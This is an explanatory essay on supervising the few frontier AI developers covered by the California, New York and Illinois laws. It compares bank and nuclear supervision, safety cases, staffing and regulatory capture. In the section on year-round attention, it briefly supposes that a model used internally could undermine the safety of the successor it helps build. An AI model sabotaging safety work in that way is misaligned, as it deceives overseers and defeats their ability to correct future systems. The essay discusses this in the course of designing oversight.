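# Advantages of supervising only a dozen frontier AI developers

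## Which developers the rules cover and what supervision means

Frontier AI developers are the firms that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training such a model takes so much computing power and money that few firms attempt it. Three American states now have laws whose heaviest duties fall only on these firms. Some lawmakers have tried to write rules for every business that builds or uses AI, but the group these three states chose is small enough for one official to know every firm by name. Whether a regulator can do better work by overseeing so few firms is mainly a question about supervision, a form of oversight best known from banking.

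### How a legal test produces a short list

The three laws are California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act, which reached its final form in March 2026, and Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Each begins with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the Californian law in the online archive AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A firm that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

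Large frontier developers have the most duties. A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish a brief transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage). A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is its plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

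The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same two numbers. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the definitions "materially identical" and concludes that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so California's is the only one of the three in force at the end of 2026. The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute, with a lower threshold, to identify the models it treats most strictly.

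New York's 2026 amendment narrowed an earlier draft by defining a "large frontier developer" by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A laboratory with billions in investment but no revenue could therefore train a model far past 10^26 operations and still escape the heavier duties.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would apply the rules to firms rather than to models above a compute threshold. Their 2025 paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They present the sum as an illustration and say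 that lawmakers could use spending on compute alone, or combine several tests.

A spending test catches few firms because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms that produce them at five to ten. Unlike a compute threshold, a spending threshold also stays selective as computing gets cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In six years, the same run would cost $12.5 million, and many firms could afford it. Under the state laws, most of those newcomers would have less than $500 million in revenue and carry only the lighter duties, so the revenue test partly achieves what Ball and Ramakrishnan want from a spending test.

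They object to compute mainly because it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Compute is also harder to count than it looks. The Californian definition settles whether to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but leaves open whether to include compute spent generating synthetic training data or compute from a run that failed halfway and restarted from a saved copy.

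The argument most relevant to supervision is that some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind come from how a firm is run rather than from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method because the firm guarded it badly, an insider might sabotage a safety-critical system, or management might quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such problems. They compare banks with drug makers. American law regulates drugs product by product because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through anything its maker does later. But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so the law regulates the bank itself. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank, and I think the comparison holds at least to the extent that the firm outlasts its models, which may be replaced twice within a year.

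Legislators' approach is somewhere between the two positions. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid statute, which applies to a firm after one large training run and then covers the firm's conduct as a whole, and they call it a sensible intermediate step. The three state laws come close to this. They cover a firm once it trains a single model with more than 10^26 operations, and its safety framework must then address internal governance, the security of unreleased models and the firm's own use of them.

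Two objections to the entity-based approach concern how many developers it covers. The first is that a firm might split its research budget among subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tools against this, such as the common-control tests of banking law, and that evasion would be conspicuous because there are so few plausible candidates. The state laws close the same gap by counting the revenue of affiliates. The second objection is that models well behind the frontier may one day be dangerous too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to how the law should treat such models.

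### Counting the firms

Nobody outside the firms can yet say for certain which developers the rules cover, because revenue is easy enough to check but developers often don't disclose their training compute. The first official list should come from New York, where the new AI office must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, under the provision reprinted in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of SB 315 contained a similar duty. These lists will omit any firm that hasn't filed because it wrongly believes it is below the threshold.

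Until then, any list of covered developers is an informed guess. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, another law firm's note, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as likely to fall under the Illinois law. California's and New York's laws use the same tests, so they should cover the same three. Meta and xAI are probably covered too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, includes both among the eight developers in its examples of frontier models as of March 2025. Any other technology company with revenue on that scale would be covered as soon as it began a training run past 10^26 operations.

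The remaining three developers among the eight are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. Their nationality does not exempt them, because according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. But the compute test might exempt them. Alibaba's entry is QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. For a model of that size to reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have needed about 520 trillion tokens, many times what developers reported using at the time. Alibaba may well have trained something larger since, but a firm can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense while its best-known model falls far below the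 legal threshold.

This is one reason published counts disagree. Another is geography. Five of the eight developers are American, which matches the bottom of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range of five to ten for the United States. Adding the three Chinese firms to that range gives a world total of eight to thirteen, and "about a dozen" fairly describes the upper part of that total.

The number of developers covered depends in large part on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised an early series of workshops on the subject, distinguish a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented capabilities from a "thicker" one that includes models somewhat behind. Only a few firms are on the thin frontier at any moment, while the number on the thicker one depends on how many months behind a model may be. They also describe a third usage, in which "frontier" means any model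 above a fixed level of risk, and point out that this category would eventually include models far behind the state of the art.

A fixed compute threshold also tends to cover more models over time. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but the firm cites projections of rapid growth. To keep its definition current, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the tests so that they fit developers who are "themselves at the frontier".

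The US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program and Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) rules also rely on safety plans that operators write themselves. But these chemical safety rules cover thousands of industrial sites, so inspectors have too many plans to read and must ration their visits and use standard forms and checklists. A regulator with ten plans could read each one closely and reread it when it changes.

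### What supervision is

Supervision is oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. For example, a bank supervisor who is concerned about a bank's loans can ask for more documents, press management to change course, or escalate, even if the bank has not broken a rule.

Rule-checking is narrower. An official checks whether the developer published a safety framework, whether it posted any changed version and its reasons within 30 days, and whether it reported any critical safety incident in time, which means within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These are yes-or-no questions that the official can often answer from outside the firm.

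Licensing differs in timing because an official decides before the firm may act. A one-off licence doesn't cover what happens afterwards, which is a serious gap when the product changes every few months. Licensing and supervision can be combined, as in nuclear power, where operators hold a licence for each site and also face continuous inspection. Toner and Fist thought licences for frontier AI were premature, partly because regulators lacked expertise and the field lacked mature practices to judge applicants against. They preferred to start with a registry, so that the government would at least know what developers were building.

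An August 2026 proposal for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by the advocacy group ARI, distinguishes checking from supervising most clearly. It would cover "a handful" of developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Federal examiners would assess whether each developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Accredited private verifiers could help with the first question, but ARI would never delegate the second. A dedicated team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, would conduct the examinations, while other teams would test the models themselves. Testers may find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while examiners may find that the developer never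 ran the test.

The short list of developers already exists in law, but close supervision of this kind is still largely a proposal. The state laws prescribe the topics that a safety framework must address but, as ARI complains, do not guarantee that what a developer writes on each topic is adequate. Officials in all three states receive confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, but the developers prepare those summaries. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, including a detailed assessment of internal controls, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor and may redact the report before the state sees it. New York may eventually go further, because its office, which is part of the state's financial regulator, has the power to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. The EU AI Office can issue a request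 for information, which formally requires a model provider to supply documents or answers.

Advocates of supervising only a dozen developers expect four gains. Officials could fit their demands to each firm's models, organisation and weaknesses, whereas a rule for thousands of sites has to suit the average one. A dedicated team could stay with one developer long enough to understand it and notice when its practices slip. Officials could also compare all the firms' practices on a single issue, which bank regulators call a horizontal review, to see which firms are lagging. Finally, enforcement should cost little because the firms are few and easy to find.

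People who accept these facts still disagree about what follows from them. Some think a regulator should take advantage of the small number of developers, because it makes close supervision possible. Others fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. They worry that a dozen rich companies with most of the world's expertise may have more influence over their supervisor than it has over them. Still others doubt that the group will stay small for long. If it grows, a system built around a dozen firms would be supervising the wrong ones, or too few, within several years.

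## The case for supervising a few firms closely

People who want close supervision of frontier developers usually begin by pointing out how little anyone knows about making these systems safe. A legislature that wrote detailed rules today would have to choose among tests and safeguards that researchers still argue about, and might have to replace its choices within a year or two. Supervision is the alternative, but close supervision takes many officials per firm, so the argument depends heavily on how many firms are covered.

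### Information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Peter Wills argues that supervision works because it combines access to a firm's non-public information with discretion over how to respond. Each power is weak without the other, since an official needs to read a developer's internal risk assessments to judge whether to delay a launch, and needs the authority to delay it to act on that judgment.

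Wills would let supervisors go well beyond collecting reports. They could sit in on internal meetings, interview employees at any level and examine new products before release. They could respond with anything from informal advice to holding up a release. He thinks this range suits AI because many of the gravest risks are still speculative. A government can watch for them now, with only a modest burden on the firms, and impose stricter measures if the evidence gets worse, whereas a fixed rule would require it to decide in advance how seriously to take the risks.

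In his scheme, the legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would first report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would then follow up on anything that looked worrying. In the early years, the supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a deployment, demand changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They would also learn about a developer's unannounced capabilities and its own use of AI tools, while the state laws give officials only the developer's summary of these matters.

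In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that supervision is justified only where no other form of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision has a real chance of succeeding. He concludes that frontier developers meet all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because laws that rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports have had very little time to succeed or fail.

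Wills also concedes that close supervision has several risks. Firms may not know how to comply when so much depends on an official's judgement, and officials may use that judgement arbitrarily or too zealously. Officials' access to company secrets makes them a target for hackers. They may also become too deferential to firms that can pay far better than the government, a danger central to the case against close supervision. Wills thinks that careful design and good hiring can contain these problems, so his case depends heavily on whether the government can hire well.

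### Attention all year round

An official could hold all of those powers but use them only once a year, on a firm she barely knows. Some supporters therefore want dedicated continuous supervision, a more demanding arrangement in which the regulator receives information throughout the year and keeps a team on one firm. In the United States, the clearest examples are the supervision of the largest banks and of nuclear power stations.

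Speed is one reason to supervise AI developers closely. Developers concentrate their safety testing around a new model's release, but they may use the model internally for months beforehand, including for research on its successor. During that time, a thief could copy the model, or the model could undermine the safety of the successor it is helping to build. An inspector who visits once a year, or only at release, could miss all of this.

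Predictable inspections are also easy to game. If a developer knows that the regulator will always ask for the same five test results, it has an incentive to prepare for those five and neglect the rest. It is harder to prepare for a team that may ask for anything. But the team can ask sensible questions only if it understands the firm, and large banks and frontier developers are so complicated that understanding just one takes several people working full time.

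All this is expensive, and supporters accept that it is worth paying for only if accidents would do great damage and the firms are few. American regulators have kept their most intensive supervision to small groups. The country has 54 nuclear power plants, and in February 2016 the Federal Reserve's top tier held sixteen financial companies, eight of them American banks. If the AI list grew much longer, supporters expect that the regulator would have to sort developers into tiers and supervise most of them less closely.

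Frontier AI has no agreed measure of risk, which weakens the comparison with banking and nuclear power. Bank supervisors can ask for a bank's value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day, and nuclear inspectors can ask for a reactor's estimated frequency of core damage. Supporters reply that a field without settled measures needs flexible officials even more than banking does, which seems right as an argument against detailed rules. But without such measures, an AI supervisor would often have to rely on her own judgement against the developer's.

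### How a dedicated team works

Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe the daily work of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversaw twelve of the sixteen companies in the top tier. They worked at the bank, and they explain who does what and give staffing figures for 2014. They deliberately do not assess whether the system does its job well.

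Each of the twelve companies had its own team, led by a senior supervisory officer who dealt with the company's chief executive and board. A deputy ran the team day to day and met the executives one level down. Financial analysts followed earnings, capital and liquidity (the company's ability to pay what it owes on time) and talked to the chief financial officer. Other members learned how each major line of business made money, or covered governance and operations. The New York Fed also assigned specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or faulty financial models, who reported to both the team's leader and their own department.

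The team supervises each company under an annual plan fitted to its risks and organisation. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System chooses the most important subjects for each company and for the group. Supervision in a given year will therefore be quite different for a company that trades derivatives than for one that mostly sells life insurance.

The team receives reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and may ask for any report or data that the company produces. Standard regulatory returns are useful for comparing companies, but the papers that managers write for one another are often more revealing, and the team is particularly interested in those that go to the board. If a serious problem never appears in the board's papers, the directors probably don't know about it. There is too much to read closely, so the team looks mainly for what has changed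 since the last report.

Supervisors meet with people from board members down to the heads of individual businesses. Some meetings have a fixed agenda. In others, the team asks about a recent decision, for example "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Supervisors need to know whom to ask, because they often put the same question to several people. Inconsistent answers can be a sign that something is wrong.

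When the team finds something troubling in reports or meetings, it investigates informally or opens a formal examination. An informal investigation can include extra meetings, special data requests and checks on a sample of transactions. In a formal examination, the supervisors write to the company, list the questions they mean to answer in a memo, do the testing, record their findings, present them at a closing meeting and send a report. Eisenbach and colleagues note that teams often prefer the informal kind because it starts sooner and is more flexible. Either kind can lead to anything from a mild written observation to a public order to stop a practice, and the team then checks whether the company has fixed the problem.

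A breakdown of staff hours in 2014 shows that much of the job is routine. Regular monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took the equivalent of 113 full-time staff, compared with 30 for programmes covering several companies at once, 25 for formal examinations of single companies and 21 for informal deeper reviews. The everyday work therefore took more than four times as many staff as the formal examinations of single companies, and an outsider would never see most of it.

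The company remains responsible for managing its own risks, and the supervisors mainly judge whether its methods are sound. A team supervising AI developers could start from the same position. It might read the safety papers given to the developer's board, ask both the head of safety and the engineer who ran a test what the result meant, and rerun the test if their answers differed. It could also ask for logs of a model's outputs with customers' details removed, the model's reasoning text from a task, or access to a version of the model without its usual refusals. Outside evaluators have already worked with some of this material.

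Such a team would probably not need desks at the developer's offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have offices at the power plants they oversee, which makes sense when the hazard is a physical process and an inspector can walk over to the equipment. Bank supervisors used to work mostly on site too, but the New York teams' share of hours spent on the companies' premises fell from roughly 90 per cent in the preceding decade to about 55 per cent in 2014. Remote access to the companies' systems had improved, and the New York Fed wanted its supervisors to share more information with one another and keep their independence. An AI developer resembles a bank in this respect, except that supervisors should go to the developer for any work that requires direct access to a model's parameters, because a second copy at the regulator would give thieves another place to steal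 them from.

### What a short list makes possible

The Federal Reserve supervises firms differently according to their size and complexity. For smaller banks, it still uses an older method, a full examination once a year that assesses the bank's condition at that moment. For large companies, it assigns a team that supervises them throughout the year. Size is part of the reason, but a regulator could hardly give every small bank that much attention even if it wanted to.

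The New York Fed's response to the 2008 financial crisis also suggests that supervisors should concentrate on one company. Before 2011 its risk specialists moved between companies for individual projects, and fewer than 5 per cent of the risk staff spent at least two-thirds of their supervisory time on a single company. After the Fed reorganised its supervision, that share rose above 30 per cent. Officials wanted people who understood how a company's risks connected with its strategy and its sources of profit, which a specialist who visits for one project has little chance to learn.

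However, supervisors assigned to a single firm may not stay with it for long. The Federal Reserve ordinarily moves senior supervisory officers to a different company after at most five years, so that someone with a fresh perspective takes over, and at the largest companies they stayed about 2.3 years on average. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time, so the regulator would have to rely on the team's records and longer-serving members to preserve much of what it knows about the firm.

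Supervising only a few firms also gives each one a stronger reason to be honest. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by concealing a failed safety test, but discovery would cost it $50 million in further investigation, delay and lost trust. Concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. An inspector who visits every third year may well leave the chance below 20 per cent. A team that sees the firm every week and asks several people about the same test is more likely to raise it above that level. Discovery also does the firm more harm when it sees the same officials every week, because they can respond to one deception by doubting everything else it tells them.

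Supervisors also have reasons to behave well, because they need the firm's help to find their way through its records, and pointless demands use up goodwill. Wills expects openness to earn a firm lighter oversight, and a firm can trust that bargain more easily if it deals with the same officials year after year. Firms could still conceal things, since employees can talk privately and even a team of twenty supervisors will depend on the firm's far larger staff to collect and sort what the team sees. A regulator with thousands of firms has the same problem and much less time for each firm.

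### Requirements fitted to each developer

A regulator with time to study each developer can also let each one choose how to make its systems safe. One way is to ask for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The regulator specifies the result it wants and leaves the developer to show that it has achieved it, rather than telling every developer to run a certain test.

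In one example of a safety case, the developer must show that its system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. To support this, it has to say which capabilities would be dangerous, explain why experts chose those, and supply test results showing that the model lacks them. It also has to state the limits of its argument. The example leaves a margin for a year's expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements have used up that margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

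Buhl and colleagues name six conditions under which a regulator should prefer this to precise rules:

- experts cannot say with confidence which precise actions would reduce the risk enough;
- rules are slow to change once they are in place;
- developers know much more than the regulator;
- the activity is very risky;
- only a few developers fall under the requirement;
- those developers can afford the work.

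When a regulator supervises only a few developers, few firms bear the higher cost of writing safety cases, the regulator spends less on enforcement, and its reviewers are likely to answer sooner and read more carefully. Careful reading matters because each safety case may rest on a different kind of argument, so the checklists that chemical safety inspectors use would be little help. Buhl and colleagues think it likely that frontier AI has few developers at present, but they are unsure how long this will last.

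Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. They also acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases create false confidence. Safety cases are particularly difficult for AI because the argument that a model is too weak to do great harm will stop working as models improve, and researchers do not yet have well-tested ways to show that a model capable of great harm will behave safely. A close supervisor could at least notice when that argument no longer held, but would have no better replacement for it than the developer.

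Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give similar advice in *From Principles to Rules*, based on a more general argument. They compare specific rules, such as an order to test models by a set protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure". Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles cope better with change but create more uncertainty for firms and more work for the regulator. They recommend starting mainly with principles, closely monitoring how developers carry them out, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and writing more rules as knowledge improves.

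They list seven assumptions behind this advice, including that developers are in the best position to invent new safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge whether a practice is adequate more easily than they can prescribe one. In practice, the advice also depends on there being few developers, which is not on the list. A regulator that enforces broad principles must form a view of each firm's conduct, and it can do that closely and often only if there are few firms. Another of the seven assumptions, that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, is easier to believe of a dozen rich companies than of thousands of ordinary ones.

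These works support one another less than they seem to, because the two 2024 papers share three authors, most of the writers belonged to GovAI, and GovAI also published the essay by Wills. The reasoning may still be right, but it is largely the work of one research community, and its evidence comes from other industries.

### How many supervisors it would take

The New York figures give a rough estimate of the staff close supervision would need. In 2014 each dedicated team had 8 to 21 members, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks added about 9 people per company. In total, the equivalent of 241 full-time staff worked on twelve companies, or about 20 per company.

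A frontier developer has fewer lines of business than a global bank, so 15 to 20 supervisors per developer seems a fair range. Ten developers would then need 150 to 200 supervisors. Thirty would need 450 to 600, which is still possible but would require a large specialised agency. Supervising 3,000 industrial sites this closely would take 45,000 to 60,000 people, more than any government would hire for the job. Staffing grows in proportion to the number of firms, so the advantage of a short list shrinks steadily as the list grows.

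It also leaves out some staff. The New York Fed's supervision group employed about 675 people in all, including those who supervised smaller banks, trained new examiners and kept the organisation running. An AI supervisor would need support staff too, and perhaps the separate model-testing teams that ARI proposes.

The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). That falls inside the range for ten developers, but 160 people could not all concentrate on the leading ten, because the EU's rules apply to every provider of general-purpose models, including many far from the frontier.

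The AI Office is still well short of that figure. It has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a European Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the ratio used for the large banks, 40 people could watch two developers closely, or nearly three at the lower figure of 15 people each. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in August 2026 that the Commission plans to fill another 40 posts. Even if every recruit joined the safety unit, it would have enough people for four or five developers.

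An AI regulator could fund itself by charging the developers it supervises, as bank regulators commonly do. If each of 200 supervisors cost $500,000 a year, including salary, equipment and support, the total would be $100 million, or $10 million for each of ten developers. That is 2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the American state laws impose their heaviest duties, and it would be a negligible expense for the largest developers.

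Finding the people will be harder, because almost everyone on an AI team would need skills that developers also want. Wills accepts that governments often will not match private pay, but he hopes that public service and real power over important decisions will attract enough talented people anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute has had some success with that approach, helped by freedom from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy and by £100 million in initial funding, more than double the AI Office's budget. At least two AI Office staff left to join the institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, so public regulators are already competing with one another for the same few people.

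## The case that a few large firms weaken their regulator

A supervisor who works full-time on one developer will learn a great deal about it but may also come to share its view of what is reasonable. Regulatory capture seldom involves bribes, and critics of close supervision think a shared outlook is likely to develop when the firms are rich, few and better informed than the government. Wei, Ezell and colleagues argue in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that AI companies already have extensive influence over the American debate about AI regulation.

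### How a small group gains influence

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry $100 million, and lobbying for it would cost $5 million. If ten firms share the saving equally, each gains $10 million, so any one of them would profit even after paying for the whole campaign. If 3,000 firms share it, each gains about $33,000 and would rather let somebody else pay. Members of the public are even harder to organize, because each person's benefit from a safer industry is small and hard to see. George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971 and concluded that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit.

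Lobbying mostly targets legislators, but regular contact with firms can make the regulator's own officials more lenient. An examiner meets the same managers every week, needs their help, and may hope to work for them one day. Even an honest examiner may then find it harder to tell intelligent, sincere people that their safety test is inadequate, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous.

A firm can also become too important to punish. Officials will hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals, banks and the armed forces rely on, and its developer knows this. The developer is less protected if customers can switch to a rival. In January 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then bought similar classified capabilities from OpenAI, according to Mint's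 *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. It would have had much more to lose by cancelling if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier.

Officials may also depend on the firms for their knowledge of the technology. Regulators who fall behind lose the ability to ask critical questions, as von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, and the danger is greater in AI because a few developers have so much influence. In most industries, an official who doubts a company's account can ask an academic or a retired engineer. Few people outside the leading AI developers have ever trained a frontier model, so even an official with no wish to please those developers may accept their assumptions for lack of alternatives.

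### A regulator with only two firms

The US Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise only two companies, far fewer than any proposed AI regulator would. These were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shareholder-owned companies with federal charters that buy mortgages from lenders. By 2006 their debt and mortgage-backed securities totaled $4.3 trillion, more than the publicly held debt of the US government, according to *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (Lockhart, 2010). Lockhart, OFHEO's last director, gave this account to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, and his own reputation was at stake.

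The two companies paid OFHEO's costs, but Congress decided how much it could collect from them. In the late 1990s this was only about $15 million to $16 million a year, according to HUD's *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates*. Because Congress controlled the regulator's money and powers, the companies had good reason to cultivate it. In the first half of 2003 they hired 46 lobbying firms and spent at least $9.7 million on lobbying, more than any other company or association, as reported in Bloomberg News' *Fannie, Freddie Armed for a Fight* (2004). At that rate, a year's lobbying would have cost about half of OFHEO's 2004 budget of around $40 million. Freddie Mac also recruited a top Treasury official soon after he resigned.

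On June 4, 2003, OFHEO told Congress that its examinations had found both companies "financially sound and well-managed". Both had in fact been misapplying accounting standards on a large scale. The chairman of a House committee later said at a hearing that the companies' former leaders had misled OFHEO, Congress and the public. Lockhart thinks that tight budgets in OFHEO's early years may have contributed to the scandals. Even so, OFHEO missed the problem with only two companies to watch, so having few companies to supervise does not guarantee that a regulator will notice deception.

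OFHEO then investigated Fannie Mae much more aggressively and soon came under attack. In 2004 the members of Congress who controlled its budget urged the president to replace its top officials, partly for missing Freddie Mac's irregularities and partly for how they were investigating Fannie Mae, National Mortgage News reported. One proposal would have withheld $10 million until the director left. Negotiators dropped it, and Congress raised OFHEO's budget by about 50 per cent to $59.2 million, according to Inman (2004). OFHEO later reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had worked with a senator's staff to help bring about one investigation of the agency, and had apparently drafted the letter in which he asked for another. The senator chaired the subcommittee that handled the housing department's budget, according to CFO (2006).

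By 2006 the regulator had won substantial concessions. Fannie Mae agreed to pay a $400 million fine, carry out more than 80 reforms and stop expanding its mortgage portfolio. OFHEO had no power to impose the same freeze on Freddie Mac, so Lockhart asked its board to accept one voluntarily, which it did after intense resistance. He kept large teams of examiners at both companies at all times, met with them at least weekly, and told the chief executives every month what they were finding.

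But the examiners could not change the law, which required capital of only 0.45 per cent against the mortgage securities that the companies guaranteed. Losses of 45 cents on every $100 of guarantees could therefore use up all the capital behind them. A month before the government took over both companies in September 2008, they still reported more capital than the law required. OFHEO could not put a failing company into receivership, as bank regulators could, and had to go through the Justice Department to litigate. The housing department, not OFHEO, approved new products. Congress strengthened the regulator's powers in July 2008, 38 days before the takeover, and Lockhart blames part of the delay on the companies' long opposition.

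OFHEO also had to worry about the mortgage market, which depended more on the two companies as other lenders withdrew. By August 2007 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were buying or guaranteeing more than 60 per cent of new mortgages. That month OFHEO refused Fannie Mae's request to lift the limits on its portfolio and its extra capital requirement, although members of Congress supported the companies. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, OFHEO later loosened those limits while both companies were reporting billions of dollars in losses.

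If Lockhart's account is fair, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did more to capture Congress than to capture their examiners. The examiners eventually knew a lot about both firms and were willing to be unpopular, but the firms had helped keep their powers weak. An AI supervisor that relied on Congress for its yearly budget could be vulnerable in the same way, even if developers paid for all of it. The comparison is limited because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a public mission to support housing, which gave legislators an unusual reason to defend them. AI developers must win legislators' support on other grounds, such as national security and competition with China.

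### Deference at the New York Fed

Bank supervisors had much stronger legal powers than OFHEO, so their failures before 2008 are better evidence about how officials behave. In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned a confidential study of its own supervision from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. Several people told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks, which made them less forceful in finding and following up on problems. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), senior Fed officers asked Beim to remove the remark because, he said, it embarrassed them, and he refused.

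Beim also found that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed that a non-confrontational style helped their work, according to a later Bloomberg News article on banks' influence over their examiners. That belief is plausible, and supporters of dedicated teams also expect goodwill to bring out information that a formal demand would miss. But an examiner who needs a bank's help to find problems may be reluctant to press it about the ones she finds, and her reluctance probably grows the longer she expects to work with the same people.

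The study is weaker evidence about whether the number of firms matters. Beim collected these opinions just after a disaster, when past caution looked worse, and the reported findings do not compare supervisors of large banks with those of small ones. He also described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems, so some supervisors may have been more afraid of their own superiors than of the banks. The New York Fed later decided to keep more specialists on a single company, which suggests that its leaders worried at least as much about supervisors knowing too little about a bank as about them becoming too familiar with it.

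### The pay gap

The EU AI Office shows how hard it can be to hire people who could challenge a developer. Transformer reported that the office's job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Even without an offer, an official at the top of that scale could know that a $1 million job at a developer would pay more than eight times her salary.

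Besides the problem of pay, recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities. In autumn 2025 it had still not filled the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit. Britain's AI Security Institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles, which helped it recruit Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

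Those two appointments complicate the usual complaint about revolving doors. People who move from a developer to the government may bring the developer's assumptions with them, but they also know where to look and which answers to distrust. None of this shows that officials in Brussels have been lenient with anyone. The empty posts do more obvious harm, because an office with too few experts has to trust more of what a company tells it.

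### When officials single out a firm

Officials who know every firm by name can also treat one of them unfairly, as Wills concedes. When a rule binds thousands of sites, an official who wants to hurt one must usually burden the rest as well, which gives each site some protection. An official who supervises only ten companies can write an order that applies to just one.

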